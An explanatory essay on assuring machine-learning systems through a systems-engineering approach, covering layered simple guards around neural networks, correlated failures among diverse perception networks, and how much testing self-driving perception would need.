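*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that attention should shift from "safe AI" to "safe use of AI", the reverse of the current trend. Conventional assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which the paper considers infeasible for machine learning. It proposes surrounding the neural network with several layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional programs that engineers can verify thoroughly.

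Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some systems require trust in learned components. The tank's shield needs only a level reading, but a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and it will probably need a neural network to find them. *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) explains that a car chooses its actions from a model of its surroundings, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of this model because it is built by learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe a range of positions between full trust and none, and accept that such systems need elements of both. For perception, they recommend measures such as using different kinds of sensor and network, and limiting each to narrow conditions of use.

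Combining different networks reduces missed detections less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If two networks each miss 1 percent of pedestrians independently, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if all the misses are among the 5 percent of pedestrians who are hardest to detect, and each network independently misses 20 percent of those, each still misses 1 percent overall while both miss one in 500. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task, where an input that one program gets wrong is probably difficult for the others too.

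Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger argument wherever a simple guard can measure everything it needs, as in the tank. Where it can't, their opponents can fairly reply that someone must still measure the reliability of perception, since the layers around it depend on that figure. The two approaches then differ mainly in how reliable the network must be shown to be. A fleet of 1,000 test cars could show that perception fails dangerously less than once per 10,000 hours by driving 30 hours each without such a failure, if those hours represented normal driving. To reach one accident per billion hours, the other layers would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of those failures, including the ones in fog, which may also impair those layers' own sensors.
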